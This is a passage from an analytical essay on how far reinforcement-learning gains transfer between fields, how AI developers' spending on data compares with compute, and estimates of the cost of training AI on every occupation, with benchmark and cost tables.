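The evidence for transfer is more encouraging in office work. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the support desk of an online computer parts shop, where a model uses 23 software tools to search orders, check warranties and compatibility, and reply to customers. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks, with another language model grading each answer against an expert's checklist.

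On 150 new tasks from the same shop, the success rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved on four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for another retailer (τ²-Bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 points |
| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 points |
| Several tool calls at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 points |
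| Single tool calls (BFCL Simple) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 points |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The trained model also took more steps per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, so it may have learned to search and check more thoroughly.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the realism, variety and quality of their environment, but they did not train a model on a simpler one for comparison. They also work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) casts some doubt on the need for realism. Its developers trained on about 2,000 tasks from synthetic environments and gained 9.8 points on the same retail test and 7.8 on another test of tool use. The two studies started from different models, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

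Gains in tool use don't always transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that in early experiments on several kinds of agent task, scores rose in the training environments but fell in unseen ones. The successful cases mostly show that learning to use some tools helps with other tools, which leaves open whether a model trained on customer support gets better at drafting contracts or reading scans.

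### What a common factor across benchmarks can show

Outside researchers can't train the leading models, so instead of running controlled experiments they can only look for patterns in published scores. If gains from targeted training carry over widely, a model that is good at one task should be good at most others, but if they don't, each model should be strongest on the tasks for which its developer bought the most data.

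Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which may mean that training gains transfer widely. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it.

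However, the essay gives two possible explanations for this pattern, and both would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

Suppose, for example, that math and coding need completely separate data, and that every company buys enough of both to raise each score by 10 points a year. Suppose also that individual models' scores typically fall about 5 points above or below that trend, independently on each test. Across models released evenly over four years, math and coding scores would have a correlation of about 0.84, even though training on one never helps with the other. Among models released within the same six months, the correlation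 would be only about 0.08.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem, since models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Comparing models of the same age would only partly solve this, because a company with a larger budget can buy more data in every field and train with more compute, so its scores on different tests would still rise together.

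The differences that remain after removing the common factor may therefore be more informative about targeted data. In Epoch AI's analysis, models score high on the second component if they are good at operating computers and other agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the essay calls the component "Claudiness". The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math. The component was only borderline significant.

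Epoch AI has since made this kind of comparison easier with separate indices for math and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the Rosetta Stone paper's method. The math index keeps the ECI's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty but recalculates each model's ability from math benchmarks alone. A model that scores 160 on math and 155 overall does as well on math as a typical model with a general score of 160.

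In September 2026 Epoch AI reported these scores for two leading models:

| Model | General | Math | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not reported | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads overall and in math, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. The 6-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's math and software scores is substantial on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 only 20 points apart. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude did better at software than their general scores would predict.

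These profiles are consistent with targeted data playing a large role, but they don't prove it, because companies also differ in their training methods and the indices don't show which difference matters. For example, the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models. Anthropic might have bought more math data, or its coding data might have started to help with math.

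Epoch AI scales the math and software indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. They can therefore show that one model is unusually good at math, but not whether the field as a whole is improving faster at math than at software.

A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no company had prepared for. Scores that followed the general index would suggest a deep common ability. This test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what companies have prepared for.

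### A transfer ratio

A researcher who controls the training can measure transfer directly. A simple measure is

T = average gain on held-out fields / average gain on trained fields

If T is 0, training helps only the fields it covers. If T is 1, other fields gain just as much. A negative T means training in one field makes the model worse in others. The table shows T for Hu and colleagues' math experiments and for the customer-support experiment. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

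| Experiment | Gain on trained field | Gain elsewhere | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, GRPO | 3.1 points | −1.8 points | −0.58 |
| Math, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, DAPO | 4.0 points | −1.3 points | −0.32 |
| Math, 3-billion-parameter Llama, GRPO | 6.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.22 |
| Customer support, GLM 4.6 | 11.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.45 |

These values aren't directly comparable, because the customer-support experiment tested related tool use while the math experiments tested law and medicine as well as code. A useful series would test the same held-out fields every year, including some that are far from the training data.

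Measured transfer also depends on the scale used. GLM 4.6 already scored 91% on one of the outside tests, so it could gain at most 9 points there. One solution is to measure gains in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On this scale, going from 91% to 95.5% counts as a large improvement because it halves the number of errors. Recalculating the customer-support result this way raises T from 0.45 to 0.84, which changes moderate transfer into nearly complete transfer. A researcher would therefore have to choose the scale in advance.

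T can also mislead when a model improves only slightly or gets worse in the trained field. In the games experiment, a model that barely improved at games could have a very large T because it improved at algebra, and a model that got worse at both would have a positive T. Researchers should therefore publish the two gains along with the ratio. They should also count losses. *Gym-V* measures "transfer breadth" by adding up a model's gains on other tasks and ignoring its losses, so a model that improved on one task and got much worse on five could still look good.

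Some gains on held-out fields will come from learning to present answers properly. To remove those gains, researchers could borrow Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' correction and give the model practice with the test's format before and after the main training. The practice would have to be brief and use unrelated questions, or it might teach the held-out skill itself and hide real transfer.

### Model size and variety of training

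No one seems to have published this ratio for successive generations of models, so nobody outside the companies can say whether transfer is increasing. The available experiments do give some evidence about whether transfer depends on a model's size or on the variety of its training.

The evidence on whether larger models transfer gains better is weak and mostly negative. Hu and colleagues conclude that they don't, because gains grew more with size in the trained fields than elsewhere. But this conclusion is based on only a few model families, and their results are erratic. The table shows one family, which was trained only on code.

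| Parameters | Gain on code | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −6.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 7 billion | 30.1 points | −23.3 points |
| 14 billion | 25.0 points | 24.3 points |

In this family, the largest model had almost complete transfer. Results vary too much for a handful of families to establish a trend in either direction. In Cheng and colleagues' better-controlled comparison, the pattern of transfer was very similar at 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that math training made larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

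*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) does find a clear benefit from model size, but for examples in the prompt rather than training. Examples from another field often hurt models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and fairly consistently helped those with 12 to 32 billion. A model that can use examples this way might also need less training in a new field, but the study doesn't test that.

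Some of the more favorable training results come from larger models, including GLM 4.6 and a 35-billion-parameter model in *ROSS* (2026). *ROSS* retrained its model on selected parts of the model's own attempts at math problems, and the model's scores rose on every test of coding and following instructions. Similar retraining on code left its math scores roughly unchanged overall. Neither study trained a small model on the same tasks, so size may not be the reason for the better results.

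There is stronger evidence that training on a wider variety of tasks helps. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments for testing, then trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, using the same settings each time. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. A larger supply of problems can't explain this, because even one environment can generate an unlimited number. But the unseen environments came from the same collection of puzzles that a program can check, so the result is only weak evidence about transfer to law or medicine.

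*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found a benefit that carried over between less similar tasks, from coding to math. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments did better on math tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The synthetic problems may have differed from the contest problems in other ways, such as difficulty.

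The *Agent-World* results suggest that variety has diminishing returns, though, and the kind of task probably matters too. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

None of these experiments directly tests the LessWrong commenter's main prediction, that each new skill will need less data than the last. A model trained on law, medicine and engineering might show no immediate gain in accounting, so T would be zero, but still learn accounting from a tenth as many examples as it would have needed without that training. To detect this, researchers would have to train models on one, ten and a hundred fields, then count how many examples each needs to reach the same score in a new field.

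## What spending on data, compute and researchers implies

If training transfers poorly between fields, AI companies have to pay for data in each one, and that spending should show up in their budgets. Economists use spending in a similar way in growth accounting, inferring how much each input to production matters from how much companies pay for it. They assume that a company wouldn't keep buying an input that added less per dollar than the alternatives.

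### From budget shares to contributions

A simple production function for an AI developer is

Y = A × Cᵃ × Dᵇ × Rᶜ

Here Y is some measure of its models' ability, C is compute, D is data and R is researchers' work. A covers everything else, such as ideas the company gets for free. The exponent b is roughly the percentage by which Y rises when data increases by 1%, and a and c are the equivalent figures for compute and researchers' work.

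If the company spends S_D on data, one more dollar raises Y by b × Y / S_D. A company that spends well adjusts its budget until the last dollar adds the same amount whichever input it buys, so

a / S_C = b / S_D = c / S_R

Each exponent is therefore proportional to the spending on that input. If the exponents add up to 1, which means that doubling all three inputs doubles Y, each exponent equals its input's share of the budget.

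Suppose a company spends $80 million on compute, $10 million on data and $10 million on researchers. The exponents are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Buying 10% more data costs $1 million and raises Y by about 1%. Buying 10% more compute costs $8 million and raises Y by about 8%, so the gain per dollar is the same.

An input's share of progress depends on how fast the input grows as well as on its share of the budget. If compute doubles while data becomes much cheaper and grows eightfold, compute multiplies Y by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and data multiplies it by 8^0.1, or 1.23. On a logarithmic scale, data provides 27% of that growth with 10% of the budget.

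### What companies spend

Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and similar companies recruit specialists and sell their work to AI developers. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the revenue of the industry that produces expert data and RL environments at billions of dollars a year, and soon tens of billions, which gives only an order of magnitude. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* by its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026). But that valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn, not what AI developers pay it now. Mercor also sells to large companies outside the AI industry, so even its exact revenue would overstate what model developers pay Mercor.

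The experts receive only part of that revenue. Barber and Denain note that clients also pay for quality control, supervision and the vendor's margin. The full price is the right number for growth accounting, because it is what the developer gives up to get the data. Estimating how much expert work went into a model requires the amount paid to the experts.

Barber and Denain cite the best-known figure for a single buyer. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic was considering a budget of more than $1 billion for RL environments over the next year. Actual spending may have been higher or lower, and the plan didn't cover other expert data, such as worked answers.

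Compute spending is much better documented, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, including salaries, marketing and any data it counted as an operating expense. Data therefore made up at most 42% of operating expenses, and the true share must be far lower. In the first nine months of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

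Some of that compute serves customers rather than improving models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Its breakdown of the filing has no separate line for data, which presumably falls under research and development.

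Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's total costs in 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

### The implied share of data

For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, we compare half of the planned $1 billion in data spending with $5.93 billion in compute spending. Staff costs are harder to estimate. Stock-based pay was $2.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by OnlyCFO. That figure includes employees who don't do research but excludes cash salaries, so it is only a rough stand-in for the cost of researchers. The table also includes scenarios in which Anthropic spent two or four times as much on data as planned.

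| Data spending in the half-year | Data's share of data, compute and staff | Data's share of data and staff |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion (half the plan) | 6% | 19% |
| $1 billion | 11% | 31% |
| $2 billion | 20% | 48% |

A calculation for the industry gives a similar result. If data companies earned $5 billion a year, all of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, data would make up about 14% of what those two spend on data and research compute. Other developers buy data too, so at that level of revenue, data's actual share of the two companies' spending would be lower.

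Data's share of spending is probably higher within RL. Barber and Denain report that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task. Data would then account for 8% to 45% of the combined cost.

Data seems to play a much larger role in Patel and Han's pre-training experiment, where it accounted for 72% of the gain when averaged over both orders, but that is a share of software progress and leaves out the growth of compute. Over the same six years, fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by about 15,600, compared with 15× from recipes and data together. Including compute lowers data's share of the total to about 16%. If software progress is 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and data accounts for 72% of that as well, its share of the total is about 42%.

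The 16% falls within the range of the budget shares mostly by coincidence. Patel and Han's gains came from better selections of public web pages, which cost a developer little beyond salaries and a modest amount of compute. Anthropic's billion was for RL environments, which the experiment didn't include. The budget and the experiment therefore cover different kinds of data, and they also measure different quantities.

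### How a small share can go with a large contribution

Web text is the clearest case of data that is worth far more than it costs, because developers can download most web pages without paying the people who wrote them. A model's answers also usually cost much less than the work that enabled the model to give them. Even expert data can be cheap for each buyer, because vendors often sell the same environment to several developers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A developer without exclusive rights can learn just as much from the environment for a fraction of that price.

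Developers also reuse data when they replace a model, but they can't recover the compute that trained the old one. This matters because models quickly become outdated. According to OnlyCFO, versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company that bought no data for a year would have a data share of zero, even though its next model depended on all the data it had bought before.

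But reuse probably doesn't change the estimate by a large factor. If a company doubles its data spending every year, this year's purchases make up half of everything it has ever bought, so counting all its purchases would only double the amount. RL tasks also become less useful as the model learns to solve them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, although a developer can still use the successful attempts as training examples.

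Accounting categories also hide some spending on data. An Anthropic researcher's pay counts as staff spending even when the work is designing a filter or checking a grader, and one founder saw "substantially more in-housing" of this work as developers built their own data teams. Generating synthetic text counts as compute spending. Dwarkesh describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses compute to find correct answers and then trains the model on them. On that view, much of the compute budget for RL is spending on data.

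The most important problem is that data and compute are complements. As Barber and Denain point out, a developer without good, varied tasks risks wasting much of its RL compute. The simple production function understates this, because it lets extra compute make up for almost any shortage of data. A formula in which the inputs substitute less easily is

Y = 1 / (0.9/C + 0.1/D)

with C and D both set to 1 at the start. Data's budget share is 10%, as it would be with Y = C^0.9 × D^0.1, and the two formulas agree closely about small changes. They disagree about large ones.

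| Change in data, with compute fixed | Effect on Y, simple formula | Effect on Y, complements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more | +1% | +1% |
| Half as much | −7% | −9% |
| A tenth as much | −21% | −47% |
| A hundredth as much | −37% | −91% |

If the second formula is closer to the truth, removing nearly all the data would drastically reduce Y, even though data takes only a tenth of the budget. But buying unlimited data without more compute would raise Y by only 11%. So data could have contributed a lot to past progress despite its small share of spending, but that doesn't mean spending much more on data alone would help.

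Budgets can also understate the value of compute. Anthropic says it is short of compute, and a company that can't get as much of an input as it wants would gain more from another dollar's worth than that input's share of its budget implies. Data may be scarce too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. Anthropic also buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and can't cancel most of its largest contracts. Its 2026 budget therefore partly reflects what it expected to need when it signed those contracts.

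### What fast followers reveal

Dwarkesh also infers that data is important from how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Dwarkesh argues that competitors can distill a leading model's data through its public interface, but can't copy its hyperparameters, training tricks or small changes to the architecture. If those hidden improvements drove most progress, competitors should be further behind.

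Some developers probably do copy on a large scale. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to $1.7–2.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says this probably includes revenue from AI companies training on Claude's answers, and OnlyCFO thinks those companies account for most of it. The estimate also covers other violations, so it is at best an upper limit on what Anthropic earned from detected copying.

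Followers can also buy data. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, that a focus on distillation misses this. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor now plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as clients. This supports the idea that data spreads easily, whether or not followers copy it from a rival's model.

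The premise that training tricks don't spread is the weaker one, because researchers publish many tricks and take others with them when they change employers. Anyone can also inspect the architecture of an open-weight model. The Muon optimizer, for example, spread from the NanoGPT speedrun to two large Chinese models, and the speedrun gained more from published techniques than from new ones.

Distillation is also weak evidence of what made the teacher good. AlphaGo Zero improved through a better learning algorithm, without any human games. A competitor could have trained a strong Go program on records of its play. That program would have learned from data alone, but how quickly AlphaGo Zero was copied wouldn't have shown that data drove the original advance. Similarly, if OpenAI improves a model through a new RL method, any student trained on the model's answers will gain some of the improvement.

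The difference in compute makes the catch-up more striking. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months. At Scher's forecast of 20× a year, the factor is 2.7. Copied outputs could explain part of the remaining gap. But Anthropic also uses compute to serve customers and to run failed experiments that a follower doesn't have to repeat, so the gap between individual training runs may be much smaller than tenfold.

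An average lag may also hide large differences between fields. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects open models won't keep up in every area. He has also pointed out that huge amounts of code are public, while the data for harder tasks is becoming more private. Comparing lags by field would therefore test Dwarkesh's argument better than the average does. If data is the main driver, followers should fall furthest behind in fields where they can neither buy the data nor easily copy a leader's outputs, even when they use the same training methods in every field.

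## What it would cost to train AI on every occupation

Millidge and the LessWrong commenter disagree mainly about what AI companies still have to buy, which the companies' budgets to date don't show. The commenter asked for the total cost of training AI on every major job, but nobody seems to have published it.

The closest published figure comes from Mechanize. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that a company would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks, measured by how long people would take to do them, before RL used as much compute as pre-training. The estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 math problems, or about six years of work at five minutes each.

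Those 10,000 years include nights and weekends, so they come to about 88 million hours. Mercor's experts earn $111 an hour on average, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. At that rate, writing the tasks would cost about $10 billion if writing a task takes as long as doing it. But Barnett and colleagues were estimating the size of one very large training run, not the cost of covering every job. They also hoped to avoid most of the writing by having models copy existing software, since a grader can check each copy against the original.

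### A simple cost model

An estimate for the whole economy needs a list of what people do at work. The usual one is O*NET, a US government database that describes 894 occupations through 17,951 job tasks, or about 20 per occupation. The total cost is then roughly

Total = J × n × (p + c) / k + E

J is the number of job tasks, and n is the number of training tasks that a model needs for each one. The price of a training task is p, and c is the compute spent on training with it. E is the cost of the simulated software. To account for transfer, k is the number of job tasks that each training task effectively covers, so it is 1 if nothing carries over. The transfer ratio from the earlier experiments can't be used as k, because it compares score gains and doesn't show how many training tasks a company could skip.

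Barber and Denain's interviewees said the price per task, p, is usually $200 to $2,000, though rare software tasks cost $20,000. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, with $2,000 as his example for law. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin.

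Expert pay varies a lot even within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. The table shows these rates alongside those in Mercor's advertisements, as reported by Dagens PS.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Mercor's advertised range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $37 | $180 | $110–$250 |
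| Law | $20 | $141 | $60–$150 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | $60–$180 |
| Software | $30 | $110 | not reported |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. The highest offers are for narrow specialties. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for experts in condensed matter physics.

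The simulated software is a small part of the total. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, that OpenAI has bought hundreds, and that developers reuse them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If every occupation needed its own copies of one complex product and four simple websites, E would be about $340 million. With ten complex products each, it would be $2.7 billion. The true figure should be lower because occupations can share software. For example, accounting and engineering tasks can use the same copy of a spreadsheet program.

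### The disputed price of compute

Barber and Denain cite a figure of $2,400 in compute per task, which was originally a forecast. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected attempts at a task to average 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4, 64 attempts of that length cost $480. They assumed a developer would use each task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt they were seeing at the time, the total for five runs would be $480.

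Their purpose was to argue that developers should pay more for tasks, because a cheap, badly made task wastes the compute spent on it. Mechanize sells expensive, carefully made tasks, so it benefits if developers believe this. The argument is still sound if the compute figure is about right.

Redwood Research's essay on scaling RL put the compute for a hard software task much lower, at $10 to $1,000. In a later discussion, its author said that Mechanize had probably overstated average spending on environments at least tenfold. Public token prices can easily be three times what a developer pays for the compute, and many training tasks are short. A reader objected that $1,000 was 10 to 100 times too low, since a run might involve 10,000 attempts. But that seems to count every attempt in a run, and a run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks.

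One training run supports a figure between those of the two sides. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody described training GLM 4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or about $280 per task for one run. Training a larger model or reusing the tasks in later runs would cost more.

### Three cases without transfer

The table shows the total for three combinations of n and p, assuming no transfer and excluding the simulated software. The compute columns use Mechanize's $2,400 per task and a tenth of that, $240.

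| Training tasks per job task | Price of each | Cost of tasks | Compute at $240 | Compute at $2,400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $0.36 billion | $0.43 billion | $4.3 billion | $0.8–4.7 billion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $18 billion | $4.3 billion | $43 billion | $22–61 billion |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $359 billion | $43 billion | $431 billion | $402–790 billion |

The highest total cost is about a thousand times the lowest. The price of a task and the price of compute each vary tenfold. The number of training tasks per job task varies a hundredfold and multiplies both prices, so it has the largest effect on the total, but there is no good public source for it.

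The cases also pair low task counts with low prices, which probably exaggerates the range. Erdil and colleagues point out that a developer with a fixed budget chooses between a few carefully made tasks and many cheap ones. If models learn more from better tasks, the more likely combinations are 100 tasks per job task at $2,000 each, which would cost $3.6 billion, and 10,000 at $200 each, which would cost $36 billion, only a tenfold difference before compute. But compute for the 10,000 tasks would cost another $43 billion to $431 billion, so a developer who bought cheap tasks in bulk would spend most of the money on compute.

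### How many training tasks one job task needs

Published training sets give a rough idea of n. The table treats each set as if it covered one occupation with 20 job tasks.

| Training set | Training tasks | Per job task |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems for DeepSeek-R1 | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Coding tasks from GitHub for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 | 1,200 |
| Mercor's professional tasks for GLM 4.7 | 1,800 | 90 |
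| Customer support for GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | 50 |

The figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the customer-support tasks come from the computer-parts shop described in the section on transfer. The numbers range from below the lowest of the three cases to above the highest. They are counts of the tasks developers used, which may be far from the number a model needs to do the job well. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not replace software engineers, and the model trained on the customer-support tasks still failed most new tasks from the same shop.

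Mercor's run allows a more direct calculation because Foody gave both its cost and its result. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, and compute brings the total to about $4.1 million. Repeating that for all 894 occupations would cost about $3.7 billion. Mercor has an interest in reporting impressive results. The tasks may also have covered several occupations, which would lower the cost per occupation. More importantly, a system that fails about three of every four tasks can't do the job. Nobody has published the cost of raising a score from 27% to 95%, and the later gains may take many more tasks than the early ones.

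Purchases by leading developers suggest larger numbers. Foody said that some of them might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, or 600,000 a year. Spread evenly, that would be 33 a year for every job task in O*NET. At that pace, one developer buying from a single vendor could reach 100 per job task in three years, 1,000 in 30 years and 10,000 in 300 years. But developers concentrate their purchases on a few valuable fields, so those may already have thousands of training tasks per job task.

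### Which jobs suit reinforcement learning

Some of the 17,951 job tasks don't belong in the estimate, because a model can't practice them in software or no grader can score the result. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to identify these tasks. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model, to judge from each task and its occupation whether the work requires a physical body. Tasks that require one score zero.

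The model then rated the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight questions. These include whether a grader can check the result, how cheaply software can simulate the setting, how much the work varies, how many decisions depend on earlier ones, and how soon feedback arrives. If S is the average rating, the task's score is

(S − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average over its job tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

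Data entry keyers score highest, at 71 out of 100, followed by correspondence clerks, proofreaders, and clerks who check credit or run payrolls. The ten lowest-ranked occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, all score zero. By broad group, office and administrative work averages 49, computing and mathematics 47, business and finance 42, and construction 8. Scores are highest among workers in mid-career and in the upper middle of the wage distribution.

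The ranking differs from an earlier, widely used measure, which rates tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists rank high on that measure but low on suitability for RL, because their results are hard to grade. Railroad conductors and gas plant operators show the reverse, because they write little but instruments quickly show whether their decisions were right. The two measures correlate at 0.88 overall but only 0.15 among tasks that don't require a body, so they agree mainly on which work is physical and very little on which desk work AI can learn.

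The scores warrant caution. The paper's abstract mentions validation against confirmed deployments, but the paper reports no such results, and its conclusion lists comparison with human experts and actual automation as future work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink did compare their scores with job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release, openings fell by 2.9% for each additional standard deviation of suitability. That result is only marginally significant (p = 0.085), and other changes in the economy could have caused it.

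The formula is also flawed because it averages the eight ratings. A task with the lowest possible rating for grading and perfect ratings for everything else would score 87.5, higher than any occupation in the study. Yet no one could train a model on that task, because the trainer couldn't tell good attempts from bad ones. The separate ratings for grading are therefore more useful for estimating cost than the overall score.

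About 41% of job tasks require a body, which leaves 10,640. At least a quarter of those are rated 3 or lower for grading, and removing them leaves at most about 8,000. A stricter filter might keep only the tasks rated 6 or higher, which make up at least a quarter of the 10,640, or roughly 2,700. In the middle case, with 1,000 training tasks at $1,000 each for each job task, excluding physical work cuts the cost from $18 billion to $10.6 billion. The first grading filter lowers it further to about $8 billion, and the stricter one to about $2.7 billion.

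These lower costs also cover less automation. Most occupations combine digital and physical tasks, so a company that paid to train AI on every digital task would still automate only part of many jobs. Ratings of how easily tasks can be graded may also improve. The scoring instructions already allowed for methods that seemed achievable within five years, including AI graders that follow an expert's checklist. Such checklists make some hard-to-grade work easier to grade, though the grading is still expensive.

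### Checking the price against GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, shows how much expert labor it takes to create realistic tasks. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on real work such as reports, spreadsheets and designs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished answer. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average.

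An expert needs seven hours on average to do one of these tasks. Suppose that writing the request and preparing the files takes another three hours, and that each of the five reviews takes one. The total is 15 hours, or about $1,700 at Mercor's average pay. Some very long tasks raise the average, though. *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of AI's economic value per unit of energy, gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks, which would lower the cost to about $1,150. Both estimates fall within Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 but exclude the vendor's margin.

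*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also adds 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI. They cover 36 more occupations, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers, bringing the total to 80. The new tasks involve a median of 4 hours of expert work and six reference files, compared with one file for GDPval. More realistic tasks therefore seem to cost more to write.

GDPval shows that *testing* a model on every occupation would be cheap. At $1,700 per test, 30 tests for each of 894 occupations would cost about $45 million. That would provide only about one and a half tests per job task, and training needs far more.

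Training also needs a grader that can score every attempt. GDPval's experts spent over an hour comparing each pair of answers. If experts had to spend an hour on each of 64 attempts, grading one task for one training run would cost about $7,100, more than writing the task. An automated grader avoids that cost. GDPval's agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. So in much professional work, even a grader that perfectly imitated one expert's judgment would give a noisy training signal.

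### AI that writes its own training tasks

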